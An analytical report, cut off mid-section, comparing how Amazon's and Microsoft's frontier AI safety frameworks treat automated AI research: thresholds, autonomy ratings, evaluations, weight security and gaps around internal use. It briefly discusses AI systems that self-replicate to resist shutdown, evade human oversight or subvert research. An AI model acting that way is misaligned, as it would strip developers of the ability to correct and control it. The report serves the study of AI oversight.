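# Automated AI research as a risk category in Amazon's and Microsoft's frontier AI frameworks

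## What the two frameworks are and how they came to be written

In February 2025, Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025). Each is a policy for managing severe risks from the most capable AI models the company builds. Microsoft released a revised edition (2026) a year later. Both companies' policies cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyber operations, and a less familiar danger, the automation of AI research. Amazon gives this last risk its own category, "Automated AI R&D", while Microsoft includes it in "advanced autonomy", its category for models that can complete expert-level tasks on their own.

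Amazon's own models are the Nova family, which it sells through Bedrock, a service of its cloud business. Microsoft's are called MAI. Amazon has also invested in Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and hosts its models, and Microsoft has done the same with OpenAI. Neither framework covers these partners' models. Amazon applies its policy to frontier models "developed by Amazon", and Microsoft writes of "Microsoft's most advanced AI models". On a literal reading, Amazon's framework would not apply to an Amazon engineer who automated research with Claude, regardless of what Anthropic's own policy required.

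### How a capability threshold works

Both documents are frontier safety frameworks, policies in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models chiefly for autonomy and research ability, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted it that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve developers that had published such a policy by December 2025.

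Most of these policies are built around capability thresholds, which are described levels of ability that trigger further duties once a model reaches them. The developer starts from a threat model, a plausible path from what an AI system can do to severe harm. It describes the ability a model would need for that path and tests its models against the description. It also commits in advance to safeguards for any model that reaches the threshold, typically tighter security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and limits on what users can make the model do. If the safeguards fall short, the developer holds the model back. This design is attractive because nobody has to predict when a dangerous model will arrive, so people who disagree about that by a decade can still agree on how to respond.

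Amazon sets one threshold in each category, while Microsoft grades a model low, medium, high or critical. Both describe the levels in words instead of test scores. Microsoft says it does so because the science of risk assessment is young and qualitative thresholds leave flexibility across models and contexts. The drawback is that someone inside the company has to judge whether test results amount to the ability described.

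That judgement is hard to make for AI research because automation comes in degrees. AI research automation means AI systems doing some or all of the work of AI research and development. METR's examples of partial automation include generating training data, designing the reward functions that steer a model's training, and general programming. A fully automated system would run the whole cycle, from the idea for a new model to its release, without human researchers. Amazon sets its threshold at full automation, and Microsoft reserves its critical rating for something close to it.

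### Why AI research counts as a risk

The risk from automated AI research is indirect, and METR gives two reasons for concern. Automated research could bring other dangerous capabilities sooner, such as the ability to design weapons. It could also let AI development move too fast for human oversight. People run the safety tests, build the safeguards and decide on releases, which takes time. If models improve much faster than people can work, a developer may have a dangerous system before it has finished testing the previous one.

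Amazon's only stated reason for treating automated AI research as a risk is that it could accelerate the development of models that pose greater CBRN, cyber or other severe risks. Before giving this warning, Amazon says the same acceleration could yield AI capabilities "critical for solving global challenges". Its other two categories don't open with a benefit. In its list of tracked capabilities, Microsoft gives no reason specific to AI research and says only that everything on the list could threaten national security or public safety at scale.

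The argument from oversight is a better case for making automated AI research a separate category than the argument that it brings dangerous capabilities sooner, but Amazon does not make the oversight argument. If the only problem were that dangerous capabilities would arrive sooner, a sceptic could reply that developers already test each new model for weapons and cyber skills, and will catch those capabilities whenever they appear. Developers could then allow for research automation as a multiplier in those tests, and it would hardly need a threshold of its own. Meta takes roughly this position in its policy, which classes automated AI research as an "enabling" capability that its evaluators should take into account. The sceptic's reply works less well against the oversight argument, because developers can test each new model only if they have enough time between models.

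AI research automation also differs from the weapons and cyber categories in who does the harm. For weapons and cyberattacks, both companies focus on outsiders. Amazon refers to "malicious actors" in both entries, and Microsoft asks how much "uplift", or added ability, a model gives an actor who wants to build a weapon or carry out a destructive attack. Amazon's entry on AI research mentions no such actor, and Microsoft defines advanced autonomy by what the model can do, without mentioning whom it might help. The most likely user of a model that can do AI research is the company that built it, which has the chips, code and staff, and a strong commercial reason to speed up its own work. Harm could therefore begin with internal use, meaning a developer's use of its own model, by employees who intend no harm and before any customer has used the model.

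Many of the usual safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its outputs and securing its weights, keep a capability away from outsiders. They do little when the developer itself uses the model to work on the next one. A promise not to release a model also does little, since the model can do research for months without a public release. Yet both companies describe their frameworks mainly in terms of misuse. Amazon defines its thresholds as capabilities that could cause significant public harm "if misused", and Microsoft says it is tracking capabilities "that could be misused".

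The contrast is one of degree, because a thief who stole the weights, or a customer with enough computing power, could also misuse an automated researcher. Google DeepMind's policy describes its version of the risk as this kind of misuse, which could spread powerful AI to people who should not have it. Security and access controls help prevent that, but they don't restrict the developer's own use.

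### From the White House to Paris

The public commitments that led to the two frameworks began in the summer of 2023 and did not mention AI research automation. On 21 July, the Biden administration announced voluntary pledges from seven companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, according to PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). The pledges applied to models more powerful than any then on the market. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to red-team such models, or deliberately attack them to find weaknesses, with significant attention to five areas. One was models' capacity to copy themselves, or "self-replicate".

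Self-replication is easy to confuse with research automation, which may produce a more capable successor. A model that copies itself onto other servers becomes harder to switch off, but each copy is no more capable than the original. The White House text does not mention research automation. It also lacks the "if this, then that" structure of a capability threshold. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary on the pledges, noted that they did not explicitly set out how red-teaming results would inform the decision to deploy a model.

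Microsoft had written a longer list of commitments of its own, dated two days before the announcement. Microsoft (2023) promised to prepare a safety plan before training any highly capable models it "may train itself in the future", and to have outside experts test those models for "dangerous capabilities". For the OpenAI models it offered on its cloud, Microsoft promised to refer customers to OpenAI's own test results.

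That autumn the UK government, preparing for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November, asked leading companies to set out their safety policies. One question came close to requesting a frontier safety framework by asking for any policy on managing increasingly capable models, including the conditions under which a company would consider it unsafe to continue. Amazon had no such policy. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) described risk evaluations of Titan, the company's models at the time. These compared the harm a malicious person could do with a model to the harm the same person could do with the internet alone, and Amazon concluded that Titan added no safety risk. Amazon also argued that the field still lacked a shared definition of a "capability", and that capability does not necessarily go with risk.

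Microsoft was further along, thanks to its partnership with OpenAI. In its reply of 26 October, Microsoft (2023) reported that the two companies had defined capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release. A joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes dated from 2021, carried out the reviews, including one of GPT-4. Microsoft did not describe the thresholds. It named biosecurity and cybersecurity as dangerous capabilities that outside testers would look for in its own future models.

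In their replies, neither company mentions autonomous models, self-improvement or self-replication, even though both had agreed three months earlier to test for self-replication. The closest Amazon came was a rule forbidding customers to let its AI services perform a weapon's lethal function without human authorization, which is a different matter. Microsoft's omissions count for somewhat less, because it asked readers to consider its reply together with OpenAI's. Still, nothing in these documents indicates that either company regarded AI research automation as a risk in 2023.

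The obligation to write a framework came from the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, again including Amazon and Microsoft, signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. They agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to monitor how close their models were to those thresholds. They also had to explain how they chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and set out in advance what they would do if a model crossed a threshold. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, they committed not to develop or deploy the model at all.

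The companies' Seoul commitments do not name any category of severe risk, whether weapons, cyberattacks or AI research. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a separate, more specific statement, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers recognised two sources of severe risk: models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight, for instance through "autonomous replication and adaptation". The statement did not bind the companies, and its examples do not include AI research automation.

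The US government did name the category that October. According to METR, President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI directed the US AI Safety Institute to test whether models could automate the development and deployment of other models with cyber, biological, chemical or autonomous malicious capabilities. Amazon's framework, published four months later, includes much the same concern that automated research could lead to models with dangerous skills in weapons and cyber operations.

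The French summit took place in Paris in February 2025. The mood had changed since Seoul, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed that speakers in Paris emphasised AI's benefits over its risks. Amazon and Microsoft still met the deadline. Amazon called its framework consistent with its endorsement of the Seoul commitments, and Microsoft wrote that its own "has its genesis" in them.

Amazon and Microsoft wrote their frameworks to meet their Seoul commitments, but neither company is known to have publicly explained why it included automated AI research. Amazon thanks METR for feedback on its draft without saying what METR advised. Microsoft credits "internal and external experts" for help with its list. It gives one criterion for inclusion, that the capabilities could emerge in the "short-to-medium term", and leaves more speculative ones to research. This implies that Microsoft did not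 regard automated AI research as a remote prospect in early 2025.

Both companies later filed reports under a voluntary scheme that the OECD runs for the G7 countries, but these add little. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), from April, repeats the company's three categories and again credits outside experts. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), from October, refers readers back to the company's framework for its risk categories.

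Including automated AI research was optional. Six of the twelve policies in METR's comparison list it as a threat, alone or within a wider category, and most of the developers behind the other six had signed the same Seoul text. Amazon and Microsoft most likely took the category from policies already in circulation. METR's first comparison of such policies, published in August 2024, six months before the Paris deadline, already listed automated AI research and development among their thresholds.

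## Amazon's threshold and the duties attached to it

Amazon deals with automated AI research in three sentences of an eight-page document. Two introduce the risk, and one sets the Critical Capability Threshold, Amazon's name for its single threshold in each category. A model reaches the threshold if it meets all of these conditions:

- It can replace human researchers.
- It can fully automate "the research, development, and deployment of frontier models".
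- Those frontier models "will pose severe risk".

A model reaches the threshold only if it meets all of these conditions. Otherwise, its research ability does not oblige Amazon to add safeguards.

### What a model must be able to do

Amazon does not say how many researchers a model has to replace, so the threshold could be read loosely to include a model that took over the work of a few. This ambiguity hardly matters, because a model that fully automates the process replaces everyone who took part in it. A model that only helped Amazon's researchers would be below the threshold, even if it made each of them five times as productive, as long as the work still needed them.

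Amazon's threshold also requires full automation of deployment, which normally means releasing a model and running it for users. On a literal reading, a model that could design, train and test its successor would not meet the threshold if engineers still had to deploy the successor. This requirement is odd because the danger comes from the ability to produce a more capable model, and the release work adds little to that danger. A sensible evaluator would probably treat such a model as meeting the threshold anyway.

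The threshold depends on what a model is "capable of", regardless of how anyone uses it. Amazon therefore cannot keep a model below the threshold just by requiring people to approve each step of the model's research.

The condition about severe risk applies to the models that the automated researcher would build. Amazon gives two examples of such risk, faster development of "enhanced CBRN weapons" and of offensive cyber methods. It introduces them with "such as" and refers to "other severe risks" in the introduction to the category, but names no others. The category therefore depends heavily on the other two categories.

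It is unclear how much this condition narrows the threshold. Read strictly, it would require evaluators to predict what a model's successors will be able to do, and a model that automates all of frontier development could still fall below the threshold because nobody had shown that its successors would be dangerous. A more natural reading is that the condition describes frontier models in general. It would then exclude almost nothing, because a system that can build frontier models unaided could presumably build one that is good at biology or hacking. Amazon's introduction to the category begins with the benefits of faster AI research, so the company may have added the condition to avoid classing a purely beneficial research system as a severe risk, which a threshold based on automation alone would have done.

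The phrase "if misused" in Amazon's general definition of its thresholds raises a similar problem, because it seems to exclude harm from a company's own well-meant research. But Amazon opens its list of thresholds by defining them again as capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks", without mentioning misuse, and the threshold for AI research does not mention it either. "If misused" probably reflects the cases Amazon had in mind, and the better reading is that a model can reach the threshold regardless of who uses it or why.

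### A higher bar than for weapons and cyberattacks

Amazon's other two thresholds concern how much a model helps a person. A model reaches the weapons threshold if it gives a non-expert enough expert-level instruction to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. It reaches the cyber threshold if it enables a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the field, to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. The AI research threshold instead requires a model to be able to work without people, so a model that multiplies what people achieve can still fall below it.

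Amazon's threshold requires full automation, which is hard to reconcile with its stated reason for the category, that automation could accelerate the development of dangerous models. Partial automation can accelerate development too. Suppose a model did nine-tenths of the work of building a frontier model in almost no time, while people took as long as before over the remaining tenth. Development would go about ten times as fast, but the model would still be below Amazon's threshold.

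Amazon's AI research threshold is stricter in one respect than its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks. For those two, Amazon counts only the help a model gives beyond "other publicly available research or tools", so a model that matches what is already available does not qualify. The AI research threshold includes no such comparison, so a fully automated researcher would meet it even if another company had already released one.

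### One threshold, with no earlier warning

Amazon's framework attaches consequences only to models that "meet or exceed" a threshold, with no lower level at which a model gets closer attention. This is somewhat unusual. According to METR, the safety policies it compared include commitments to assess whether models are approaching a threshold. The Seoul commitments, which Amazon signed, also require companies to monitor how close their models are to a threshold. Amazon sets no safety margin in case its tests underestimate a model's capabilities, and it does not require evaluators to tell senior leaders when a model falls just short of a threshold.

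A single threshold requires only a yes-or-no judgement, which leaves less room to argue over intermediate grades. It works well enough when it is set low enough to serve as a warning. Amazon's weapons threshold arguably is, since a model that can instruct an amateur is still some way from one that could run a weapons programme. The AI research threshold is at the top of the scale. A model that reaches it can, by definition, already build its successors without people, so Amazon's first formal warning would come when there was least time to respond.

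Protecting a model's weights against a capable thief can take a long time, so a company that starts only when a test shows that a model has reached a threshold will be late. Amazon partly addresses this in its security appendix, where it says it is designing more advanced protections in time for the capabilities its thresholds describe. It gives no dates and does not specify the protections.

### From the first test to the launch decision

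As the first step in its process, Amazon promises to test frontier models "on an ongoing basis", including during training and before deployment, and to retest deployed models before any major update that could meaningfully raise their capabilities. It does not say how often it will test during training. It also does not define a frontier model, so the company can decide which of its models go through the process.

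The main test is the maximal capability evaluation, which is meant to find the "outer bounds" of what a model can do in each risk category. Its value depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools or extra training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. For example, a model tested on AI research without a code editor or enough computing time could look much weaker than it is. Amazon sets no minimum for elicitation.

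Amazon lists three evaluation methods and expects to need more than one in most cases. Automated benchmarks score models on public and private sets of tasks. Specialists from inside and outside the company red-team the model. Uplift studies are controlled trials that compare people with and without access to the model. These studies fit AI research poorly, because Amazon describes them as measuring a person's ability to carry out "a specific type of attack", and the AI research threshold involves neither an attack nor a person. That leaves benchmarks and red-teaming, and Amazon names no benchmark for AI research. It aims for tests "as closely correlated" with its thresholds as possible, which acknowledges that the tests are proxies.

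If a model reaches the threshold, Amazon must add two kinds of safeguard, aimed mainly at misuse and theft. Safety Measures stop users from drawing out the dangerous capability after deployment. Amazon's examples include removing risky material from the training data, training the model to behave as intended, filtering prompts and outputs, and making the model's safety training hard for customers to undo. Security Measures keep unauthorised people away from the weights and the safeguards themselves. For example, Amazon already encrypts model data and intermediate versions of a model, and restricts access to approved staff who log in with hardware tokens.

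These examples are measures Amazon already had in February 2025. In the framework, Amazon promises "appropriate" safeguards for a model that reaches the AI research threshold but does not list any additional measures. An outsider could therefore check whether Amazon had added something, but would have no standard for deciding whether it was enough.

Amazon has to conduct a safeguards evaluation, in which its staff examine the model again with protections in place and judge whether the protections adequately reduce the risk. Amazon's example of success is preventing malicious actors from reliably eliciting the capability. If the protections fail, Amazon promises not to deploy the model until it has found and applied better ones.

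The evaluation team reports any result over the threshold to the senior vice president in charge of the model's development team, the Chief Security Officer, and legal counsel. Senior leaders then review the plan for safeguards, including how Amazon will measure whether they work, and must approve the safeguards before deployment. They also review the safeguards evaluation as part of a "go/no-go decision" on the launch.

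Everyone in this chain works for Amazon, and the senior vice president leads the team that built the model and presumably wants to release it. The Chief Security Officer provides some counterweight. Amazon also accepts some outside scrutiny: METR reports that it has worked with the company to pilot frontier risk assessments, and Amazon uses outside red-teamers. But the framework gives no outsider a say in the decision or a right to see the report it is based on, and it assigns no role to Amazon's board.

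When Amazon launches a frontier model, it promises to publish information about the model's safety and security evaluation in documents such as service cards, which are short public descriptions of a model. Amazon does not commit to any particular content, so it could keep this promise by describing its tests in general terms, without disclosing that a model had reached a threshold.

### What applies before a public release

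Some of these duties begin as soon as Amazon has a test result, while others apply only if it plans a release. This difference matters most for automated AI research, because harm could begin with internal use, before any release.

| Duty | What triggers it | Does it cover a model that only Amazon's staff use? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximal capability evaluation | Training, a planned deployment or a major update | Yes, at least during training |
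| Report to senior leaders | A result over the threshold | Yes |
| Security Measures | A finding that the model has reached the threshold | Yes |
| Safety Measures | The same finding | In principle, though their purpose is to work after deployment |
| Safeguards evaluation | New safeguards, before deployment | Unclear |
| Leadership approval and go/no-go decision | A planned deployment | No |
| Publication | A launch | No |

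Under Amazon's framework, if a test during training showed that a model could replace human researchers, Amazon would have to inform its leaders, and its engineers would have to protect the weights. Amazon also says it will use the framework to guide "model development and launch decisions". But it does not promise to pause training, and it sets no limit on what its own staff may do with the model. After securing the weights, Amazon could use the model to develop a successor without making another formal decision or telling the public.

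Amazon's framework never discusses internal use, which leaves a little room for argument about whether "deploy" covers it. Amazon sometimes writes that it will not "publicly" deploy or release a model without safeguards, and sometimes just that it will not deploy it. Giving a model to thousands of engineers across the company is deployment in the ordinary sense, so a strict reader could say that leadership must approve it first. The sentences with "publicly" suggest that Amazon meant something narrower.

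In its Seoul pledge, Amazon agreed not to develop or deploy a model that is unacceptably risky, but the core commitment in its framework covers only deployment. AWSInsider (2024), a trade news site, described the pledge as an agreement to "kill development" of systems that can't be made safe enough. Amazon has not withdrawn the pledge, but its framework contains no procedure for deciding to stop development, and Amazon has not said who would make that decision.

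The gap was already under public discussion when Amazon published its framework in February 2025. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a post published the month before by METR, which also commented on Amazon's draft, argued that testing before deployment is not an adequate way to manage AI risk.

Amazon could have required the same approval before its staff used a model that had reached the threshold for research as it requires before a launch. There is a reasonable case for treating internal use more lightly than release, because a developer has to run a model to find out what it can do, and a few hundred vetted employees on a monitored network pose less risk of misuse than the general public. But requiring approval would not ban internal use, and it would have burdened Amazon little, since by its own account no model should reach the threshold until it can do research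 without humans.

Amazon's public position still centres on release. In September 2026, during a debate about slowing AI development, a spokesperson said that models "should be released when they're ready" and safe. The company did not call for a slowdown, according to a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026).

### The version in force

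Amazon promises to review the framework at least once a year, and to update it "as necessary" and in connection with significant technological developments. It does not promise to publish the results of these reviews. The first review was due by February 2026.

A search on 6 December 2026 found no version of the framework later than February 2025, and so no change to its category for AI research. Other documents are consistent with this. In its October 2025 report to the OECD, Amazon linked to the February text. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of companies' published policies, had a "last updated" entry for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but only a publication entry for Amazon. In January 2026, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), a team at Amazon, evaluated the company's Nova 2.0 Lite model under the framework and used the same three risk categories.

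Amazon may have kept its promise by carrying out its annual review and deciding that nothing needed to change. But its models have changed a good deal. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that the company was retiring most of the Nova family, including Nova Premier, to concentrate on one new frontier model. On 1 December, Amazon (2026) released Ergo, a model for carrying out software engineering and other long tasks without human input. Ergo has 598 billion parameters, according to Amazon's page for the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

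Ergo is probably well short of the AI research threshold. On FrontierML, a public benchmark that Amazon lists under science and machine learning, Ergo scored 24.5, compared with 57.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, Ergo succeeded 20.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.2. Neither test measures the threshold directly, but a model with these scores is unlikely to be able to run frontier development by itself.

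Ergo's open weights matter more for the framework than its scores do, because anyone can download the model, run it on their own hardware and retrain it on their own data. The framework has no separate provision for such releases, and several of its safeguards depend on Amazon keeping control of the model. Security Measures cannot keep outsiders away from weights that Amazon has published, and customers can run the model on their own machines without Amazon's filters on prompts and outputs. Amazon's promise to retest a deployed model before a major update does not help when someone else makes the update. If a future open-weights model reached the threshold, Amazon would have to rely on whatever protections it had trained into the model, and its leaders could not undo the release.

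## Microsoft's autonomy scale and the duties attached to it

Microsoft grades advanced autonomy on four levels, while Amazon has a single threshold. In the February 2026 edition of its framework, Microsoft describes what a model at each level can do and sets a rule for deploying it. It lists security requirements separately, and these also become stricter at higher levels.

| Rating | What the model can do on its own | Rule for deployment | Security |
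| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | A small number of basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour | Allowed under Microsoft's general AI rules | Baseline |
| Medium | More complex tasks, including software tasks that take a person a few hours, but with human help when complex errors occur or its environment changes | Allowed under Microsoft's general AI rules | Baseline |
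| High | A range of general tasks that take a person several days, correcting complex errors itself; or the vast majority of coding tasks at an expert's level | Further review and mitigations | Protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders |
| Critical | The entire AI R&D pipeline at a fraction of human labor costs, greatly accelerating AI R&D | Further review and mitigations | Highest level, which needs further development |

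Microsoft mentions AI research in its one-sentence definition of advanced autonomy and again only at the critical level. The three lower levels concern how long a model can work without help and how well it codes, so a model could receive a high rating without any test of its ability to do AI research.

### What the order of the levels assumes

Microsoft's ordering of the levels reflects an assumption that a model will be able to do days of general work, or code like an expert, before it can automate AI research. This assumption is safe for full automation. A system that runs the whole research pipeline has to write code, keep long experiments going and recover from errors, so it would almost certainly meet the description of the high level too.

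The assumption is less likely to hold for partial automation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Writing code belongs mostly to the design of experiments. The paper cites a study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. A model that was very good at this could save a laboratory months of failed experiments, even if people or another model wrote all the code, but this skill would not affect its rating on Microsoft's scale.

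So far, though, automation has come largely through software. Chan and colleagues point to the leading companies' coding products and note that existing benchmarks also concentrate on software engineering. If this continues, a model on its way to automating AI research will first get a high rating for its coding, the level at which most of Microsoft's extra duties begin. That would limit the harm from leaving AI research until the critical level.

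The gap between the high and critical ratings is a bigger problem. A model that codes as well as an expert gets the same rating as one that does nine-tenths of a laboratory's research, although human oversight may weaken long before automation is complete. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who stop doing hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, while AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can review. They add that automation could also help oversight, because AI systems leave fuller records of their work than people do, and researchers with less routine coding to do could spend more time checking the work.

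To find out which effect is stronger, Chan and colleagues want companies to track how researchers spend their time, how often AI systems subvert the research process, and what those systems have permission to do. Microsoft's levels include none of these measures, so a highly rated model would keep the same rating even if the company handed most of its research over to it.

Microsoft now favors finer distinctions in public policy. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls on governments to set "graduated boundaries" for autonomous AI research, with stronger safeguards as autonomy increases.

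### Where one level ends and the next begins

Advanced autonomy is the only category in which Microsoft's levels include a measurable quantity, the time a task would take a person. But Microsoft does not say how often a model must succeed at tasks of that length, so two careful evaluators could give the same model different ratings. Chan and colleagues report that the best model when they wrote succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert coder 70 minutes. The same model could manage longer tasks if evaluators accepted a 50% success rate.

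There is also a gap between medium and high. A model that reliably does a full day's work and corrects its own mistakes exceeds the medium description, which assumes human help, but falls short of the "multiple days" required for high. Microsoft has no rule for such cases. Rounding up would be the cautious choice, because a high rating brings further review.

On a literal reading, a model that fully automated AI research would not reach the critical level if running it cost as much as paying the researchers it replaced, even if it finished their work in a tenth of the time. Microsoft may have added the cost condition because a company can run thousands of copies of a cheap automated researcher, while an expensive one would add only about as much capacity as a few extra staff. Still, the cost of running a model can fall quickly, and a company in a hurry might pay the higher price.

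It is also unclear whether "majorly accelerating AI R&D" is a further condition or a result Microsoft expects from full automation. Chan and colleagues note that a shortage of computing power could limit the speed-up, since even an automated researcher has to wait for chips to run experiments. If acceleration is a condition, a model that could do every researcher's job might not be rated critical because of a lack of hardware. It is more sensible to read acceleration as the expected result, because a company can buy more chips after the model is rated.

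### Screening with general benchmarks

Microsoft rates only some of the models it builds. It starts with a leading indicator assessment, which screens models using general benchmarks. The assessment covers any model subject to the frontier-model requirements of laws such as the EU AI Act and the California and New York statutes. Microsoft also screens a model after fine-tuning (further training) that uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

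The framework focuses on Microsoft's own models, but its fine-tuning rule also covers other companies' models. An OpenAI model, for example, could enter the process if Microsoft retrained it heavily enough. If Microsoft does not know how much computing was used to train an outside model, it sets the trigger at a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

The screening covers six abilities that Microsoft considers precursors to its tracked high-risk capabilities:

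- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- long-context reasoning, which means working with very long inputs
- spatial understanding and awareness
- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

AI research is not on the list, although the last two items are close to what the autonomy levels describe.

Microsoft has three rules for choosing benchmarks. The best models should typically score below 70% on a benchmark, because a test that every strong model passes cannot show which is strongest. The benchmark has to measure an advanced ability, such as mathematical reasoning, rather than an application, such as predicting financial markets. It also needs enough questions to allow for the randomness in a model's answers.

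The 70% rule requires Microsoft to replace its tests as models improve. This keeps the screening sensitive but makes results hard to compare from one year to the next. Outsiders also cannot easily check the results, because Microsoft's framework names no benchmarks and gives no pass mark. The rule against applications might exclude a benchmark of AI research if Microsoft regards research as an application rather than an ability.

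Microsoft screens a model four times before release: during pre-training (when the model learns from a very large body of data), after pre-training, after post-training (which refines the model for use), and before deployment. It repeats the screening at least every six months because new tools and fine-tuning can make an existing model more capable. The early checks matter most for AI research, since a model can be useful to its developer long before release. Microsoft says early screening allows it to pause and review a model that shows signs of significant improvement.

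A model that shows "frontier capabilities" in the screening is then tested more closely. Microsoft's 2025 definition of this phrase was, roughly, a clear advance on the best existing models, but the current edition of its framework does not define the phrase.

Screening makes sense for a company that builds many small, fast models with little chance of being dangerous. But it could miss a model that is unremarkable on general benchmarks yet unusually good at AI research, for instance because Microsoft trained it for that purpose. Microsoft plans to move towards testing directly for its tracked high-risk capabilities, including advanced autonomy, as evaluation methods mature.

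### The deeper capability assessment

In the deeper capability assessment, Microsoft tests whether a model has a tracked high-risk capability at the high or critical level. It first works out specific scenarios for each capability, including who might cause the harm and the technical obstacles to it. Its evaluators then combine adversarial testing with systematic measurement. They must record their assumptions, methods and results, and any doubts about the tests' validity.

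Microsoft also brings in outside evaluators, some to test the model themselves and others only to review Microsoft's own tests. In-house experts who are independent of the model's development team decide when to involve outsiders, which makes it harder for the developers to avoid scrutiny. But the outside evaluators seem to specialise mainly in fields other than automated AI research. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes work with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in high-severity risks, and its examples are biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

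Microsoft promises "concerted efforts" to elicit a model's full capabilities during evaluation. Its evaluators may fine-tune a model for the ability under test, improve the prompts, connect the model to tools, or set up several copies to work together. Using several copies is particularly useful when testing for automated AI research, because a team of agents might automate it even if a single agent could not.

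Microsoft also wants its evaluators to extrapolate from the resources they use in elicitation to those available to the actors in its threat models. The actor might be a small group with a modest budget in the case of a biological weapon, but for AI research it is most likely Microsoft itself, and no test can draw on the whole company's resources. The evaluators would have to estimate what a model could do with perhaps a thousand times the resources of the test, and Microsoft gives no method for this.

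Even so, the rule is more demanding than what most companies promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Microsoft's 2025 edition, which has almost the same passage on elicitation, scored 75% for showing that its elicitation would match the efforts of potential threat actors, and only one company scored higher. Microsoft's overall score was 18%, equal to the median.

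Microsoft does not base the rating on test results alone. In what it calls a holistic risk assessment, it may also consider factors outside the model, including social and institutional conditions, and how much the model adds to tools that are already available, including freely downloadable models from other companies. This comparison works reasonably well for weapons, since a model that gives an attacker no new information adds little danger, but it works less well for AI research. If one company has already automated its research, a second company that does the same adds to the overall pace of development, and its staff still have to keep up with their own models. Stelling and colleagues warn more generally that companies could weaken their standards together over time if they measure risk relative to competitors.

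The holistic assessment can also take account of potential safeguards in the product built around the model, yet Microsoft uses the outcome of the deeper capability assessment to assign a "pre-mitigation" rating. If evaluators have already factored in safeguards, the rating does not show what the model could do without them. An engineer with direct access to the model might then be using something more capable than its rating suggests.

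Microsoft repeats the deeper capability assessment when a deployed model's risk profile changes materially, for example because customers gain the ability to fine-tune it.

### What follows from a high or critical rating

Microsoft may deploy a model with a low or medium rating under its ordinary safeguards. High and critical ratings have the same entry in the table, "further review and mitigations required", so a model that can do several days of office work goes through the same formal procedure as one that can run AI development by itself.

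This arrangement has the advantage of starting the procedure early. But customers also want AI agents that can work independently for days, so high ratings could become common among commercial models. Reviewers might then treat the procedure as routine, and they would have no separate process for a model that reached critical.

Security is the main difference between the two ratings. Every model that goes through screening gets baseline protection. At the high level, Microsoft wants to withstand most cybercrime groups and insiders. It encrypts the weights, uses several layers of defence in case one fails, and has security testers simulate attempts to steal the model. At the critical level, it expects to need tamper-resistant workstations with detailed logging, and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network that holds the weights. A large model's weights are a huge file, so a slow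 connection gives defenders more time to notice a theft. Microsoft says these practices still need work and investment, so a model could reach the critical level before suitable protection was ready.

At the "high" level, Microsoft also limits access to the weights of its most capable models, except for "core research" and for safety and security teams, so the people most likely to use a model to build its successor would keep their access.

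Microsoft's safety mitigations have to bring the model's rating down to low or medium. Microsoft's examples are training the model to refuse harmful requests, telling customers about its limits and prohibited uses, monitoring for abuse, and releasing it first to a small group of trusted users. Most of these suit the risks from weapons and cyberattacks better than those from automated AI research. A request to make a training program run faster is not harmful in itself, and a model that refused such requests would be of little use to programmers.

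The requirement to lower the rating is also hard to apply to autonomy. If a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, the user gets less help, so a lower rating makes sense. But the autonomy levels describe only what a model can do. Read literally, they mean that a model's rating would fall from high to medium only if the model became less capable, so that it could manage a few hours of work instead of several days and needed a person to fix complex errors.

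Microsoft could instead restrict what the model may do without permission. In its transparency report, Microsoft describes such controls for its agents, including limits on which tools they can use and human approval for sensitive or irreversible actions. Copilot Cowork, one of its products, asks before sending messages or changing content unless the user has already given permission. These controls could keep a capable model from acting alone, and would be a more sensible way to manage autonomy than making the model less capable. But Microsoft has not said whether they would lower an autonomy rating, and they work only while people use the model through a product that enforces them.

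### The decision to deploy and the promise to pause

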